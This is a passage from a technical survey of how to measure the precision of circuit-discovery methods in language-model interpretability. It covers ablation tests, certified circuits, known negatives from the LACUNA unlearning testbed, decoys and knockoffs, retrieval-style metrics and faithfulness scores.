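| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Unclear |

The docstring result is unclear because the paper's main table lists the circuit as minimal, but according to an appendix, fewer than half of the circuit's edges stand out from the reference edges. The induction circuit's pass is also less impressive than it looks because the circuit came from Conmy and colleagues, whose search method deletes edges that have little effect.

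Shi and colleagues removed edges from the IOI and Greater-Than circuits, least important first. They could delete about 20% of the edges in IOI and about 50% in Greater-Than with little loss of faithfulness. Published circuits therefore contain superfluous edges as well as gaps, at least under this definition of a circuit. Even so, for all four circuits from trained models, removing the circuit did significantly more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model.

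The same procedure would work for the 22 components, with two cautions. If the recovered circuit is missing something, a random path may restore it, in which case some of the reference edges are relevant. This should be rare when the true circuit is a small part of the model. More seriously, the test removes one edge at a time, so both branches of an OR gate will look unnecessary.

A backup can look like an attribution error because ablating either one may have no effect. Experimenters can tell them apart by ablating the planted parts and then measuring the component's effect again. A backup's effect should grow, as it did for the backup heads in the IOI circuit, while an attribution error should still have no effect.

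To identify feeders and readers, one has to test the path through which they act. For a suspected feeder, one ablates the host component while holding the planted parts at their normal outputs. If the damage disappears, the component was acting through the planted parts. For a suspected reader, one ablates the planted parts while holding the host component at its normal output. If this repairs some of the damage, the component was passing on what the planted parts wrote.

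### Ablation on other tasks

A general component will pass most of these tests because the behaviour depends on it. Identifying it as general requires looking at other behaviours.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* has the most detailed measurements so far. It tested five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, on six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, it selected the top-scoring 10% of components. It defined the task's circuit as the components selected for at least half of the prompts.

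Consistency is the share of the components selected for a single prompt that are also in the task's circuit, averaged over prompts. Specificity compares two drops in accuracy on a task, one from ablating the task's own circuit and the other from ablating the circuits of the other five tasks. The table gives median consistency and the average difference between the two drops, for EAP-IG and for relevance patching, a related method with a modified gradient.

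| Measure | Method | Heads and MLP layers | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Consistency | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity | EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity | Relevance patching | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

The choice of unit therefore changes what the 22 components are likely to be. If they are heads and MLP layers, many will probably be general. If they are neurons, more will be specific to the task, but a different set of prompts might have produced different neurons. The study used zero ablation for its main results, but the contrast also held with mean ablation, where the EAP-IG gaps were 1.6 and 36.1 points.

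Discarding every component that also appears in another task's circuit mostly failed to isolate the components specific to a task. The study split each pair of circuits into a shared part and two exclusive parts, then ablated each part separately. For addition, the exclusive components accounted for 95% of the accuracy on addition and only 25% on other tasks. For the other five tasks, ablating the exclusive components harmed other tasks about as much as their own, or more. A component's absence from other circuits is therefore weak evidence that it is specific, and experimenters need to test this by ablation.

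In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six EAP-IG circuits: 14 of the model's 28 MLP layers and three attention heads. One of the heads mostly attends to the marker at the start of the text, which researchers often interpret as a way for a head to do nothing. Another attends to whatever the task is about, giving 34% of its attention to the digits in addition and 47% to the names in IOI. Calling this head a false positive for IOI seems too strict, since it apparently collects the names that the model has to choose between. But it would be a bad target for someone who wanted to disable only IOI.

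For the running example, experimenters would ablate each of the 22 components on several unrelated tasks that the host does well. They should compare the damage with that from ablating random components of the same type, because removing any MLP layer tends to hurt performance. This applies the idea behind the whole-circuit net score to single components. The tasks need to be unrelated because even a correct component can contribute to closely related behaviours. In the DEL benchmark for stored text, for example, some neurons also contributed to similar sequences.

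### The host before planting

Experimenters can also run the same method on a copy of the host saved before planting, with the same prompts, ablation and budget, and see which of the 22 components it selects again. Planting cannot explain a component that is selected both times. The component may be general, it may belong to an older route, or the method may select it regardless of the task.

The host's original performance helps decide between these. GPT-2-large failed almost every Tracr-Injection prompt before training, so it can't have had much of an older route. But the hosts in the INJ benchmark for stored text could already predict ordinary English. If a host already had some ability, experimenters can ablate the suspected components in the unplanted copy. If those components form an older route, ablating them should remove that ability and have little effect on unrelated tasks.

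If the host can't do the task at all, the comparison should use the ranking of components and leave out faithfulness, because there is almost no behaviour for a circuit to reproduce.

Feeders and readers should show the opposite pattern, absent from the circuit before planting and present afterwards, even if their weights stayed the same, because the planted parts now use what they compute. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) similarly compared circuits before and after fine-tuning on arithmetic tasks. Fine-tuning added nodes mainly in the middle and later layers, and most of the added and deleted edges were in the middle layers.

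Some of the difference between two circuits is noise. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, circuits from resampled versions of one prompt set shared, on average, 56% of their combined edges (a Jaccard index of 0.56). Two selections of 30 components with the same index would have about 22 in common, so about eight would seem new even if nothing had changed. Experimenters should therefore first run the method twice on the unplanted host, with different prompts, to see how much the results vary.

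*TuCo* (2025) also compares outputs directly. It feeds the same input to a layer of the fine-tuned model and to the corresponding layer of the original, then subtracts the original's output to get what fine-tuning added at that layer. This could help locate the new computation after Tracr-Injection. It would not find feeders or readers with frozen weights, because their layers give the same output as the original layers on the same input.

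A more extreme control is a copy of the model with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a neuroscience experiment in which researchers showed pictures of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard analyses of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond to social emotions. The paper argues that interpretability has the same problem, since several kinds of method, including causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of randomly initialised networks. If a discovery method often selects the same late MLP layers in a random network, finding them in the planted model is poor evidence that they contribute to the behaviour.

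### Discovery on new prompts

Components that are artifacts of the setup should disappear when the setup changes. Experimenters can test for this by drawing many new samples from the prompt set, rerunning the method on each, and comparing how often it selects planted and unplanted components. If the method finds most of the planted components in 95 of 100 runs, an unplanted component that appears in only 20 is suspect.

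For whole circuits, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* tentatively suggests a minimum average Jaccard index of 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. Two circuits of 30 components each would have to share about 27 to reach 0.8.

Resampling prompts can't show that a component depends on the sentence template if every sample uses the same one. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups according to template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. So experimenters should vary the template too. If a component appears with only one template, the model may really use it for sentences of that form. It is a false positive only if the circuit is supposed to cover the behaviour in general.

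Other settings can also change which edges are recovered. For Greater-Than in a small Llama model, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* compared two versions of EAP-IG. One summed the scores and replaced outputs with averages, and the other took medians and used outputs from contrasting prompts. The circuits had 28 and 10 edges and shared only three, yet they reproduced the model's answers about equally well. Neither set of settings is obviously wrong, so counting one circuit's edges as errors when they are missing from the other would mostly measure the choice of settings.

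Attribution errors can remain after all of this, because a fast method may make the same mistake on every prompt. *Demystifying Variance* proves that EAP-IG can rank components in the wrong order because it uses an average gradient, even when the components' effects are additive.

For example, let *t* run from 0 at one prompt to 1 at the other. Component A outputs *t*², and the model adds the square of that output to the logit difference. Component B outputs *t*, and the model adds 0.8 times that output. The true effects are 1 for A and 0.8 for B. A's gradient is 2*t*², which averages 0.67, so EAP-IG gives A a score of 0.67 and B a score of 0.8. EAP-IG scores A too low because it weights every stretch of the path equally, although A's output changes mostly near the end, where its gradient is largest. The paper's method, CEAP, weights each gradient by how much the output changes in that stretch,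 which gives the right scores here.

The remedy for a short list is exact patching, which requires only 22 extra runs per prompt for 22 components.

### What certification guarantees

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) turn repeated discovery into a mathematical guarantee. They delete each prompt with probability *p*, run any discovery method on the remaining prompts, and repeat this 1,000 times. If the method selects a component in more than a share τ of the runs, with allowance for sampling error, they certify it as in the circuit. If the method leaves the component out in more than a share τ of the runs, they certify it as out. Otherwise they abstain and leave the component out of the final circuit.

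Suppose that someone now adds, removes or replaces up to *r* prompts. With probability at least *p*ʳ, the random deletions remove every prompt affected by the edits, and the method receives the same data as it would have before. The edits can therefore lower a component's selection rate by at most 1 − *p*ʳ. A component that started above τ stays above one half if

*r* ≤ log(1.5 − τ) / log *p*

For IOI, Anani and colleagues used *p* = 0.95 and τ = 0.9, so the guarantee covers up to nine edits to a set of 100 prompts. Their theorem states that the component would be certified again on the edited prompts, but their proof shows only the slightly weaker result that the method would still select it in most runs.

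In GPT-2 small, the certified circuits performed as well as ordinary EAP-IG circuits with 58% fewer edges for IOI, 38% fewer for a harder version of IOI and 75% fewer for Greater-Than. All the certified circuits got every test prompt right. This is good evidence that many unstable edges are unnecessary. But the certified IOI circuit had about 4,200 edges, four times as many as Conmy and colleagues' version of the published circuit, so removing unstable edges still leaves many to explain.

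### Why a stable component may still be wrong

The guarantee applies when the prompts change but the discovery method stays the same, so it can't correct an error that the method makes on nearly every set of prompts.

Some components are stable because all the prompts share some feature. Anani and colleagues also tested image classifiers, and many of the neurons that certification dropped from the digital watch circuit responded to hands and wrists. These neurons were unstable because only some of the pictures had a prominent wrist. If every picture had shown one, the wrist neurons would probably have been certified.

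*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* seems to have found a case like this in Gemma-2-2B. The components it studied were features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's activations as a small number of active features. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across IOI prompts left accuracy at 100%. Ablating each prompt's own top features instead cut the probability of the right name by a factor of more than 100,000. The study concludes that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick the name differ from prompt to prompt.

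Stability can also come from the method's bias toward certain components. EAP-IG selects mostly MLP layers in Gemma-2-2B, which has only 26 of them. For addition, MLP layers made up nearly all of the 24 components the study selected for each prompt. A method that picked 24 of the 26 layers at random for every prompt would have a consistency of 100%, because each layer would appear in about 92% of the selections. We can therefore learn very little about addition from high consistency in this model. The Boolean logic circuits were also consistent, yet ablating them did little more damage than ablating random components of the same types.

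Stability is therefore best used to rule components out. A component that appears only with particular prompts can't be a reliable part of a general account of the behaviour, but one that always appears still has to pass the ablation tests.

### Sorting the 22 components

Suppose the experimenters apply these tests to the 22 components and get the following results, which are invented:

1. They rerun discovery on resampled prompts, new templates and a second type of ablation. Four components rarely reappear, so they are products of the setup.
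2. They patch the other 18 exactly, with the planted parts intact and again with them ablated. Three have no effect either way and are attribution errors. Two have an effect only when the planted parts are missing, so they are backups.
3. They ablate the remaining 13 on unrelated tasks. Four do as much damage there and are general.
4. They run the method on the unplanted host, which could already answer some of the prompts. Three of the remaining nine were in its circuit and still contribute, so they belong to an older route.
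5. They hold the planted parts, and then the host components, at their normal outputs. The last six turn out to be feeders or readers.

If the eight recovered planted parts are correct in every sense, the precision of the whole selection is as follows.

| Kind | Number | Needed | Specific | Smallest sufficient set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeder or reader | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Backup | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
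| General component | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Older route | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Attribution error | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Product of the setup | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct, with the 8 planted parts | | 21 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Precision | | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

The three precisions are close, but the components counted as correct differ. Only 14 of the 30 components are correct in all three senses, and 23 are correct in at least one. Reporting only a precision of 0.65 would hide this disagreement.

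The labels also depend on the order of the tests. A feeder that many tasks use counts as general here because the test on other tasks comes first. It is safer to run every test on every component and publish the results, so that readers can apply their own definition. That is manageable for 22 components, but with thousands of neurons, experimenters would have to test a random sample.

Finally, the experimenters should ablate the seven apparent errors together and leave the other 23 recovered components running. Each of the seven looked irrelevant by itself, but two of them could be the branches of an OR gate. If the behaviour breaks, at least one of the seven labels is wrong.

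## How can a testbed obtain known negatives?

To sort the 22 components, experimenters had to test each one after the method selected it. If they knew beforehand that some components lie outside the circuit, they could count each one a method selects as a false alarm. Strict training (SIIT) makes every component outside the circuit a known negative, but researchers have used it only on small models. In a pretrained host, experimenters can obtain known negatives by keeping separate contents in separate places, adding decoys, or auditing a random sample of the unplanted components.

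Suppose that 40 of the 146 unplanted components in the running example are known negatives, and that the method selects four of them. If it is just as likely to select any other irrelevant component, its false-positive rate is about 0.1, and

precision ≈ 1 − false-positive rate × (*N* − |*T*|) / |*S*|

This gives 0.55 if the circuit has 20 components and 0.60 if it has 37, whereas the estimates from recall alone were 0.53 and 0.99. The circuit's size matters much less here because most of the model lies outside the circuit at either size. If the selected-at-random assumption also holds, one can solve for the size. A recall of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.1 produce a selection of 30 components only if the circuit has about 21.

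Precision estimated from a small sample of known negatives has a large sampling error. If a discovered circuit of 25 components includes four of 40 known negatives, the 95% interval for its precision runs from 0.27 to 0.77, which is no narrower than the range possible without any known negatives. A useful testbed therefore needs many known negatives, which are easier to obtain for neurons or single weights than for heads.

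### Separate contents in separate places

Boglioni and colleagues used this approach in LACUNA, a July 2026 testbed for unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it no longer reveals certain information. In LACUNA, that information is personal data about invented people, so the results concern stored data and not circuits.

They divided 1,200 profiles into six groups and assigned each group a random, non-overlapping 5% of the weights in two pretrained models, OLMo-2 1B and OLMo-3 7B. Training on text about a person changed only the weights assigned to that person's group, while training on ordinary text changed all the weights. Three groups contain profiles that an unlearning method should erase (the forget groups), and three contain profiles that it should keep (the retain groups). About 15% of the eligible weights are forget weights, 15% are retain weights, and 70% belong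 to no group. With only 1% or 2% of the weights per group, neither model memorised enough profiles to be useful.

If the planting left the chosen weights looking unusual, a method could find them from that alone. Boglioni and colleagues trained a classifier to detect such a difference, and it reached an F1 of 0.485, compared with 0.438 for guessing. The retain groups are a further safeguard because their weights went through the same kind of training as the forget weights, so a method that only detects trained weights would select both.

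Scoring an unlearning method starts with giving each weight a number based on how the method changed it. The number can measure the size of the change, whether the change reverses the one made by the planting, or how it compares with the change the same method makes to a model without the planting. Each version of the number gives an AUC, with the forget weights as positives and all other weights as negatives, and the method's final score is the highest of these AUCs.

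The table shows the range of AUCs over four kinds of personal data and, for email addresses, the percentage of tokens in the forget answers that the model still gets right after unlearning.

| Method | AUC, 1B | AUC, 7B | Email tokens still right, 1B | Email tokens still right, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 0.500 | 63.2% | 37.1% |
| MemFlex | 0.500–0.501 | 0.500 | 36.8% | 1.6% |
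| SimNPO | 0.515–0.516 | 0.512–0.516 | 17.7% | 9.8% |
| OracleGrad | 0.913–0.915 | 0.910–0.911 | 1.6% | 1.6% |

OracleGrad, a simple method, is given the list of forget weights and changes only those. The other three methods work without it, and their changes are spread almost at random, even when the model stops giving the answers.

SimNPO's small lead over chance probably has little to do with the forget profiles. When Boglioni and colleagues counted the retain weights as correct too, its AUC rose slightly, to between 0.514 and 0.522. This is roughly what we would expect if SimNPO changed forget and retain weights equally, and both slightly more than the other weights. Without the retain weights as a second planted group, SimNPO's small lead would have looked like weak evidence of correct localization.

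Changing the right weights seems to make the erasure last longer. Boglioni and colleagues briefly trained the unlearned models on other personal data, then queried them 200 times for each of the 100 profiles they were supposed to forget. For email addresses, AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked many profiles, SimNPO fewer and OracleGrad the fewest. But SimNPO prevented leaks of phone and driver's license numbers as well as OracleGrad did, so precise localization is not always necessary.

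LACUNA scores the weights that a method *changes*, and these may differ from the weights where the data is stored. A model can stop revealing an address because the method altered later weights that read it. The two methods that choose where to edit also had little chance of a good score. AlphaEdit edits whole matrices in a fixed set of layers, and MemFlex picks whole modules, but every large matrix contains about the same share of forget weights, so no choice of matrices could be much better than another. (Within the modules they edited, their scores were no better.)

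Circuit discovery methods would face the same mismatch, since every head and neuron would contain some forget weights. Assigning whole heads and neurons to each group would fix this. Boglioni and colleagues tried this in preliminary tests and found that the models memorised about as well, so a version of LACUNA for circuit discovery looks feasible.

### When is a retain component a negative?

According to the training record, no forget profile ever changed a retain weight, but the model may still use the retain weights when it answers a question about a forget profile. All six groups were trained on similar text, including questions with the same wording, so the retain weights may encode what an email address looks like or how to answer such a question. They would then help with every profile, even though they store nothing about the people in the forget profiles.

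The 70% of weights in no group are even less certain to be negatives. Training on ordinary text kept changing them throughout the planting, and they could have adapted to the forget weights' new outputs. Most of them also carry the general language ability that any answer needs.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured a related kind of leakage. They trained small models from scratch on stories in English and Spanish, and reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 MLP neurons in each layer for Spanish. Text labelled as Spanish changed only the reserved part and the embeddings. They left some Spanish text unlabelled, so it could change every weight. After training, they removed the reserved part and measured how much Spanish the rest of the model had learned.

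In one model, the unlabelled Spanish came to 144 million tokens, but the rest of the model performed only as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Shilov and colleagues call the ratio of the second number to the first leakage, and here it is 0.7%. In their largest model, which had 64 million parameters, leakage was between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. Leakage was higher in smaller models. Unlabelled Spanish still mostly changed the reserved weights, probably because the model was already using them for Spanish.

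This is encouraging for LACUNA, where the unmasked text is ordinary and should contain much less of the planted content. But Shilov and colleagues also trained their models to handle some of the English with the reserved part switched off, and LACUNA has no such step. Low leakage also means only that the rest of the model can't produce the behaviour alone. Components in the rest may still be necessary when the reserved part is on, in which case they belong to the circuit.

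To use retain components as known negatives for circuit discovery, experimenters would have to ablate them all together and check that the model still answers questions about the forget profiles. If it does, they can count each selected retain component as a false alarm. If it doesn't, some retain components help with both sets of profiles, and the experimenters should plant a second behaviour that is less similar to the first.

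### Adding decoys

Biologists who identify proteins from mass spectrometry data have a similar problem, because they don't know everything that is in a sample. They check their software by adding known wrong answers to its database, such as protein fragments from a species that isn't in the sample. The software can't distinguish these from the other entries, so the number of them it reports indicates how many of its other reports are false.

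Wen, Freestone and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of false discovery rate control in tandem mass spectrometry analysis*, work out what such a test can establish. Let *r* be the number of decoys divided by the number of real entries. They estimate the share of false reports, counting both decoys and real entries, as

selected decoys × (1 + 1/*r*) ÷ (selected decoys + selected real entries)

The 1/*r* term accounts for real components selected by mistake, which nobody can observe directly. Suppose someone adds 156 decoys to GPT-2 small, one for each component, and a method selects 30 real components and three decoys. About three of the 30 real components are then probably false alarms too, so roughly 6 of the 33 selections are false, or 18%. This estimate tends to be too high because some real components belong to the circuit, so the decoys outnumber the irrelevant components. Leaving out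 the 1/*r* gives 3/33, or 9%, which is only a lower bound. Of the 17 published studies that Wen and colleagues reviewed, several wrongly used this lower bound as proof that their error rate was low, and only three had a valid analysis.

### Knockoffs

*Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Knockoffs* (Barber and Candès, 2014) develops a stricter version in which every variable gets its own decoy. The goal is to control the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of false selections among everything selected. An FDR of 10% means that precision averages 90%, though it may be higher or lower for any single selection.

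The procedure has four steps:

1. For each variable, construct a knockoff that has the same correlations with all the other variables as the original does. Do this without looking at the outcome that the variables are supposed to predict.
2. Fit one model to the originals and knockoffs together, and measure how important each is for predicting the outcome.
3. Give each pair a score *W*, which is positive if the original is more important and negative if the knockoff is.
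4. Select every variable with *W* of at least *t*, where *t* is the lowest threshold that satisfies the inequality below.

(1 + number of variables with *W* ≤ −*t*) ÷ (number of variables with *W* ≥ *t*) ≤ *q*

Here *q* is the target FDR. An irrelevant variable is equally likely to score positive or negative against its knockoff, so the number of large negative scores estimates the number of irrelevant variables among the large positive ones. If 30 variables pass the threshold and two have negative scores at least as large in magnitude as the threshold, the left-hand side is 3/30, which just meets a target of 0.1. The extra 1 keeps the estimate above zero when there happen to be no large negative scores, so a target of 0.1 requires at least ten selections. Barber and Candès prove that the FDR stays below *q* in a linear model with Gaussian noise and at least as many observations as variables.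 Later work extended the method to other kinds of outcome when the distribution of the variables is known.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied knockoffs to Pythia-70M, a small language model. A sparse autoencoder had split the model's activations after layer 3 into 32,768 features. Enkhbayar took the 512 with the highest average activation, recorded their values on 4,096 sentences from film reviews, and used them to predict whether each sentence was positive or negative. With a target FDR of 0.1, the procedure selected 129 features. At most 11 knockoffs can have scored higher than their real features by the margin required for selection, since a larger number would have raised that threshold.

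The 10% figure matters for precision, but it may not hold for circuits, partly because the knockoffs came from a Gaussian distribution. Their correlations were roughly right, but sparse features are often exactly zero and never negative, whereas Gaussian values are almost never zero and often negative. The guarantee requires that an irrelevant feature and its knockoff be equally likely to score higher, and these knockoffs may not meet that requirement.

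The outcome was also the sentence's sentiment label rather than the model's behavior. A feature can predict the label even if Pythia-70M never uses that feature, and Enkhbayar notes that the method finds associations that need not be causal. The paper concludes that the other 75% of the features carry no relevant signal, but its evidence does not establish this, because a feature with a real but weak signal could easily miss the threshold.

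### What a decoy must share with an irrelevant component

For the estimate to hold, a discovery method must be as likely to select a decoy as a real component that has no role in the behaviour. The decoy therefore has to match the real component in every property that affects selection, including layer, type, output size, how much the output varies between prompts, how sensitive later components are to it, and how strongly it correlates with the outputs of components that do matter.

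An extra head with zero output would be useless as a decoy for activation patching because its effect would be exactly zero. A real irrelevant head has a small effect that varies between sets of prompts and sometimes passes the cutoff. The method would therefore select decoys less often than real irrelevant heads and look more precise than it is. A part planted for an unrelated behaviour is better because it has ordinary weights, but it may be nearly inactive on the test prompts. In that case, it would poorly represent a general component such as an MLP layer, which is always active and often selected.

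Researchers who compare selected components with random ones also have to decide which properties the two groups should share. For each feature under test, *PhysSAE* (2026) chose the ten other features with the most similar average activation and output weights. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find* (2026) compared discovered sets of 100 attention heads in a vision-language model with random sets that had the same number of heads in each layer. In a test of whether the heads could steer the model, none of the discovered sets clearly beat these random sets. But four of them beat all 20 random sets that also matched the heads' attention, so the result depended on the choice of control.

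Even well-matched decoys give misleading results if there are too few. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) used decoys to look for patterns in a language model's errors, such as more mistakes on long questions. Each decoy is a real yes-or-no property of the questions, with its values shuffled among them. In simulations with no real patterns and 41 candidate properties, the procedure selected at least one false pattern 23% of the time with 100 decoys and 10% with 1,000. When there are few decoys, all of them can easily miss a threshold by luck, which makes the estimated share of false findings zero. The formula for this estimate also lacks the extra 1 that Barber and Candès use.

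As of December 2026, no published study seems to have built decoy components for circuit discovery. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues used a coarser control that applies to the whole model. They scrambled the attention weights and MLP biases of a trained network so that it no longer showed the behaviour, then ran discovery methods on it to see whether they still returned a circuit that reproduced the behaviour. This can show that a method finds circuits that don't exist, but it doesn't identify any negatives in the trained model, so it can't be used to calculate precision.

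A search can also control the FDR without decoys. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this in a search for behaviours of large generative models, where the number of hypotheses depends on what the search finds. A similar approach might suit an automated search for components, but each component would still need a valid statistical test of whether it matters.

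### Auditing a random sample

An audit needs no decoys and no assumption about how the planted parts were chosen. The experimenters draw a random sample of the unplanted components that the method selected and put each one through the ablation tests from the previous section. In the running example, suppose they audit 11 of the 22 and find that 7 contribute to the behaviour. The best estimate is that 14 of the 22 contribute, so

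precision ≈ (8 + 14) / 30 = 0.73

The hypergeometric distribution gives a 95% confidence interval of 9 to 18 contributing parts among the 22, which puts precision between 0.57 and 0.87. This interval is wide, but narrower than the range of 0.27 to 1 that the planted parts alone allowed. The same calculation works for a circuit of any size.

With only 22 components, one might as well test them all. Sampling is more useful for neurons. If a method selects 3,000 unplanted neurons and 64 of a random 100 contribute, the interval for the share of the 3,000 that contribute is about 0.54 to 0.73. The interval would be almost the same for 30,000 neurons, because precision depends mainly on sample size.

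In the same way, experimenters can estimate recall on the whole circuit by auditing the components that the method left out. This is harder because few of those components matter. Suppose experimenters test a random 31 of the 124 components that were neither planted nor selected, and one contributes. They would estimate that the method missed four of the 124, which would give the circuit 28 components and the method a recall of 22/28, or 0.79. But the number missed among the 124 could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 18, so recall could be as low as 0.52 even if the estimate of 14 is exactly right.

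These intervals assume that the tests are always right, and a test that overlooks backup components will make precision look too low. The experimenters can check for this by mixing the planted parts into the sample without telling the testers. If the testers conclude that two of the eight recovered planted parts do nothing, they are probably overlooking some of the host's components too, unless those two parts really are idle. The experimenters should also choose a definition of a circuit before they draw the sample.

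### Measures from document retrieval

An audit of a whole ranking leaves some components labelled correct, some labelled wrong and the rest unlabelled. People who evaluate search engines have worked with this kind of data for decades, because nobody can check the relevance of every document in a large collection.

A standard measure in that field is average precision. For each relevant document, one computes the precision of the list down to that document, and then averages the results. If unjudged documents count as irrelevant, the score falls as the number of judgements shrinks. Buckley and Voorhees (2004), in *Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information*, proposed a measure called bpref that ignores unjudged documents. With *R* documents judged relevant,

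bpref = average over relevant documents of (1 − irrelevant documents ranked above it / *R*)

where only the first *R* documents judged irrelevant count. Yilmaz and Aslam, in *Inferred AP*, instead estimate average precision itself from a random sample of judgements. For a relevant item at rank *k*, if the sample covers the whole list, their estimate of precision is

1/*k* + ((*k* − 1)/*k*) × (share of the judged items above it that are relevant)

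The first term counts the item itself, which is relevant, and the second estimates the relevance of the unjudged items above it from the judged ones. The second term also includes a small constant in case no items above it have been judged. The table applies both measures to an invented ranking of eight components, six of which the experimenters have audited.

| Rank | Audit result | Contribution to bpref | Estimated precision |
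|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In the circuit | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Not audited | | |
| 3 | In the circuit | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Outside the circuit | | |
| 5 | In the circuit | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| 6 | Not audited | | |
| 7 | Outside the circuit | | |
| 8 | In the circuit | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Average | | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Counting the two unaudited components as wrong would give an average precision of only 0.69.

Inferred average precision is the better measure of how good a method is. Yilmaz and Aslam tested both measures on search systems from a 1999 competition by hiding most of the judgements at random. The table shows each measure's typical error relative to average precision computed with all the judgements, and how well it preserved the order of the systems (Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders).

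| Judgements kept | Error, inferred | Error, bpref | Order, inferred | Order, bpref |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.81 |

Comparing the errors is a little unfair, since bpref is not an estimate of average precision. The two are close for ranking the systems.

Neither measure distinguishes well between methods when the key has only planted parts. With no components judged irrelevant, nothing can lower a method's bpref, so every method that ranks all the components scores 1. Inferred average precision is hardly more informative. All the judged components above a planted part are themselves planted, so the estimated precision is about 1 for every planted part except possibly the highest-ranked one. That part has no judged components above it, so the small constant sets the share to one half. With ten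 planted parts, any method that ranks all the components therefore scores between about 0.95 and 1. Buckley and Voorhees point out that bpref is valid if, at a given rank, a relevant document is as likely to have a judgement as an irrelevant one. A planted key completely fails this condition because no irrelevant component has a judgement.

An audit fixes only part of the problem, because pooling its labels with those of the planted parts gives the planted parts too much weight. In the running example, the experimenters know the label of every recovered planted part but have checked only half of the other recovered components. Each audited component therefore has to count twice, as it did in the estimate of 0.73, where 8 + 2 × 7 gave 22 correct components. In *A Sampling Technique for Efficiently Estimating Measures of Query Retrieval Performance*, Aslam, Pavlu and Yilmaz also estimate standard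 retrieval measures from a sample of judgements.

The sample must also be fair to every method being compared. If experimenters audit only the components that one method selected, they will know little about a second method that selects different ones. Buttcher, Clarke and colleagues (2007), in *Reliable Information Retrieval Evaluation*, studied this bias in search engine tests, where the judged documents come from the systems that took part. They corrected for it by automatically building an unbiased set of judgements from the biased ones. This gave more accurate evaluations than bpref, especially when there were many judgements but they were heavily biased against some systems. Experimenters can avoid the bias in their own audits by sampling from all the components that any of the methods selected.

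## Can faithfulness replace the missing precision?

Auditing components takes many ablations, and most studies of pretrained models instead measure the circuit's faithfulness, which doesn't require knowing the true circuit. But a highly faithful circuit can still contain many false positives.

### Faithfulness at one size and at many

Let *m* be a number that measures the behaviour, such as the logit difference. Mueller and colleagues define the faithfulness of a recovered set *S* as

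*f*(*S*) = (*m*(*S*) − *m*(none)) ÷ (*m*(all) − *m*(none))

Here *m*(*S*) is the result with only *S* left on, *m*(all) the result for the full model, and *m*(none) the result with every component ablated. A circuit that recovers nothing scores 0, and one that matches the full model scores 1. The score can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that reduce the model's preference for the right answer, such as the Negative Name Movers.

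Faithfulness usually depends on the number of edges a method may keep. MIB therefore measures it at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges, and summarises the resulting curve in two ways. With *k* as the share of edges kept,

CPR = ∫ *f*(*S*ₖ) d*k*

CMD = ∫ |1 − *f*(*S*ₖ)| d*k*

CPR (integrated circuit performance ratio) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD (integrated circuit-model distance) is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best. If faithfulness stays between 0 and 1, the two add up to 1, so they contain the same information. They differ when circuits outperform the model. For IOI in Gemma-2-2B, EAP-IG has a CPR of 3.20, so its circuits favour the right answer about three times as strongly as the full model does, on average. MIB builds the circuits for CPR from the edges with the highest scores, which tends to leave out harmful ones.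 For CMD it uses the edges with the largest absolute scores, and EAP-IG's CMD is 0.04. CMD is the better metric for explaining what the model does, including its mistakes.

Both numbers mostly reflect large circuits, because half of the area lies between 50% and 100% of the edges. For IOI in GPT-2 small, a random ranking of edges has a CPR of 0.25, which is the area under a curve that stays at 0 up to half the edges and then rises in a straight line to 1. Hanna and colleagues look for circuits with 1% to 2% of the edges. As long as faithfulness stays between 0 and 2, everything below 2% adds at most 0.02 to the CMD. Two methods with CMDs of 0.01 and 0.03 could therefore be equally good or completely different at the sizes people want to study.

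### Does faithfulness rank methods as a complete key would?

Mueller and colleagues call faithfulness "fuzzy and unbound". They use the AUC over edges instead for their one model with a known circuit, a six-layer transformer trained on IOI. The table compares those AUCs with the CMDs for IOI in GPT-2 small.

| Method | AUC, known circuit (higher is better) | CMD, GPT-2 small (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
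| EAP-IG, interpolating activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| EAP with mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 |
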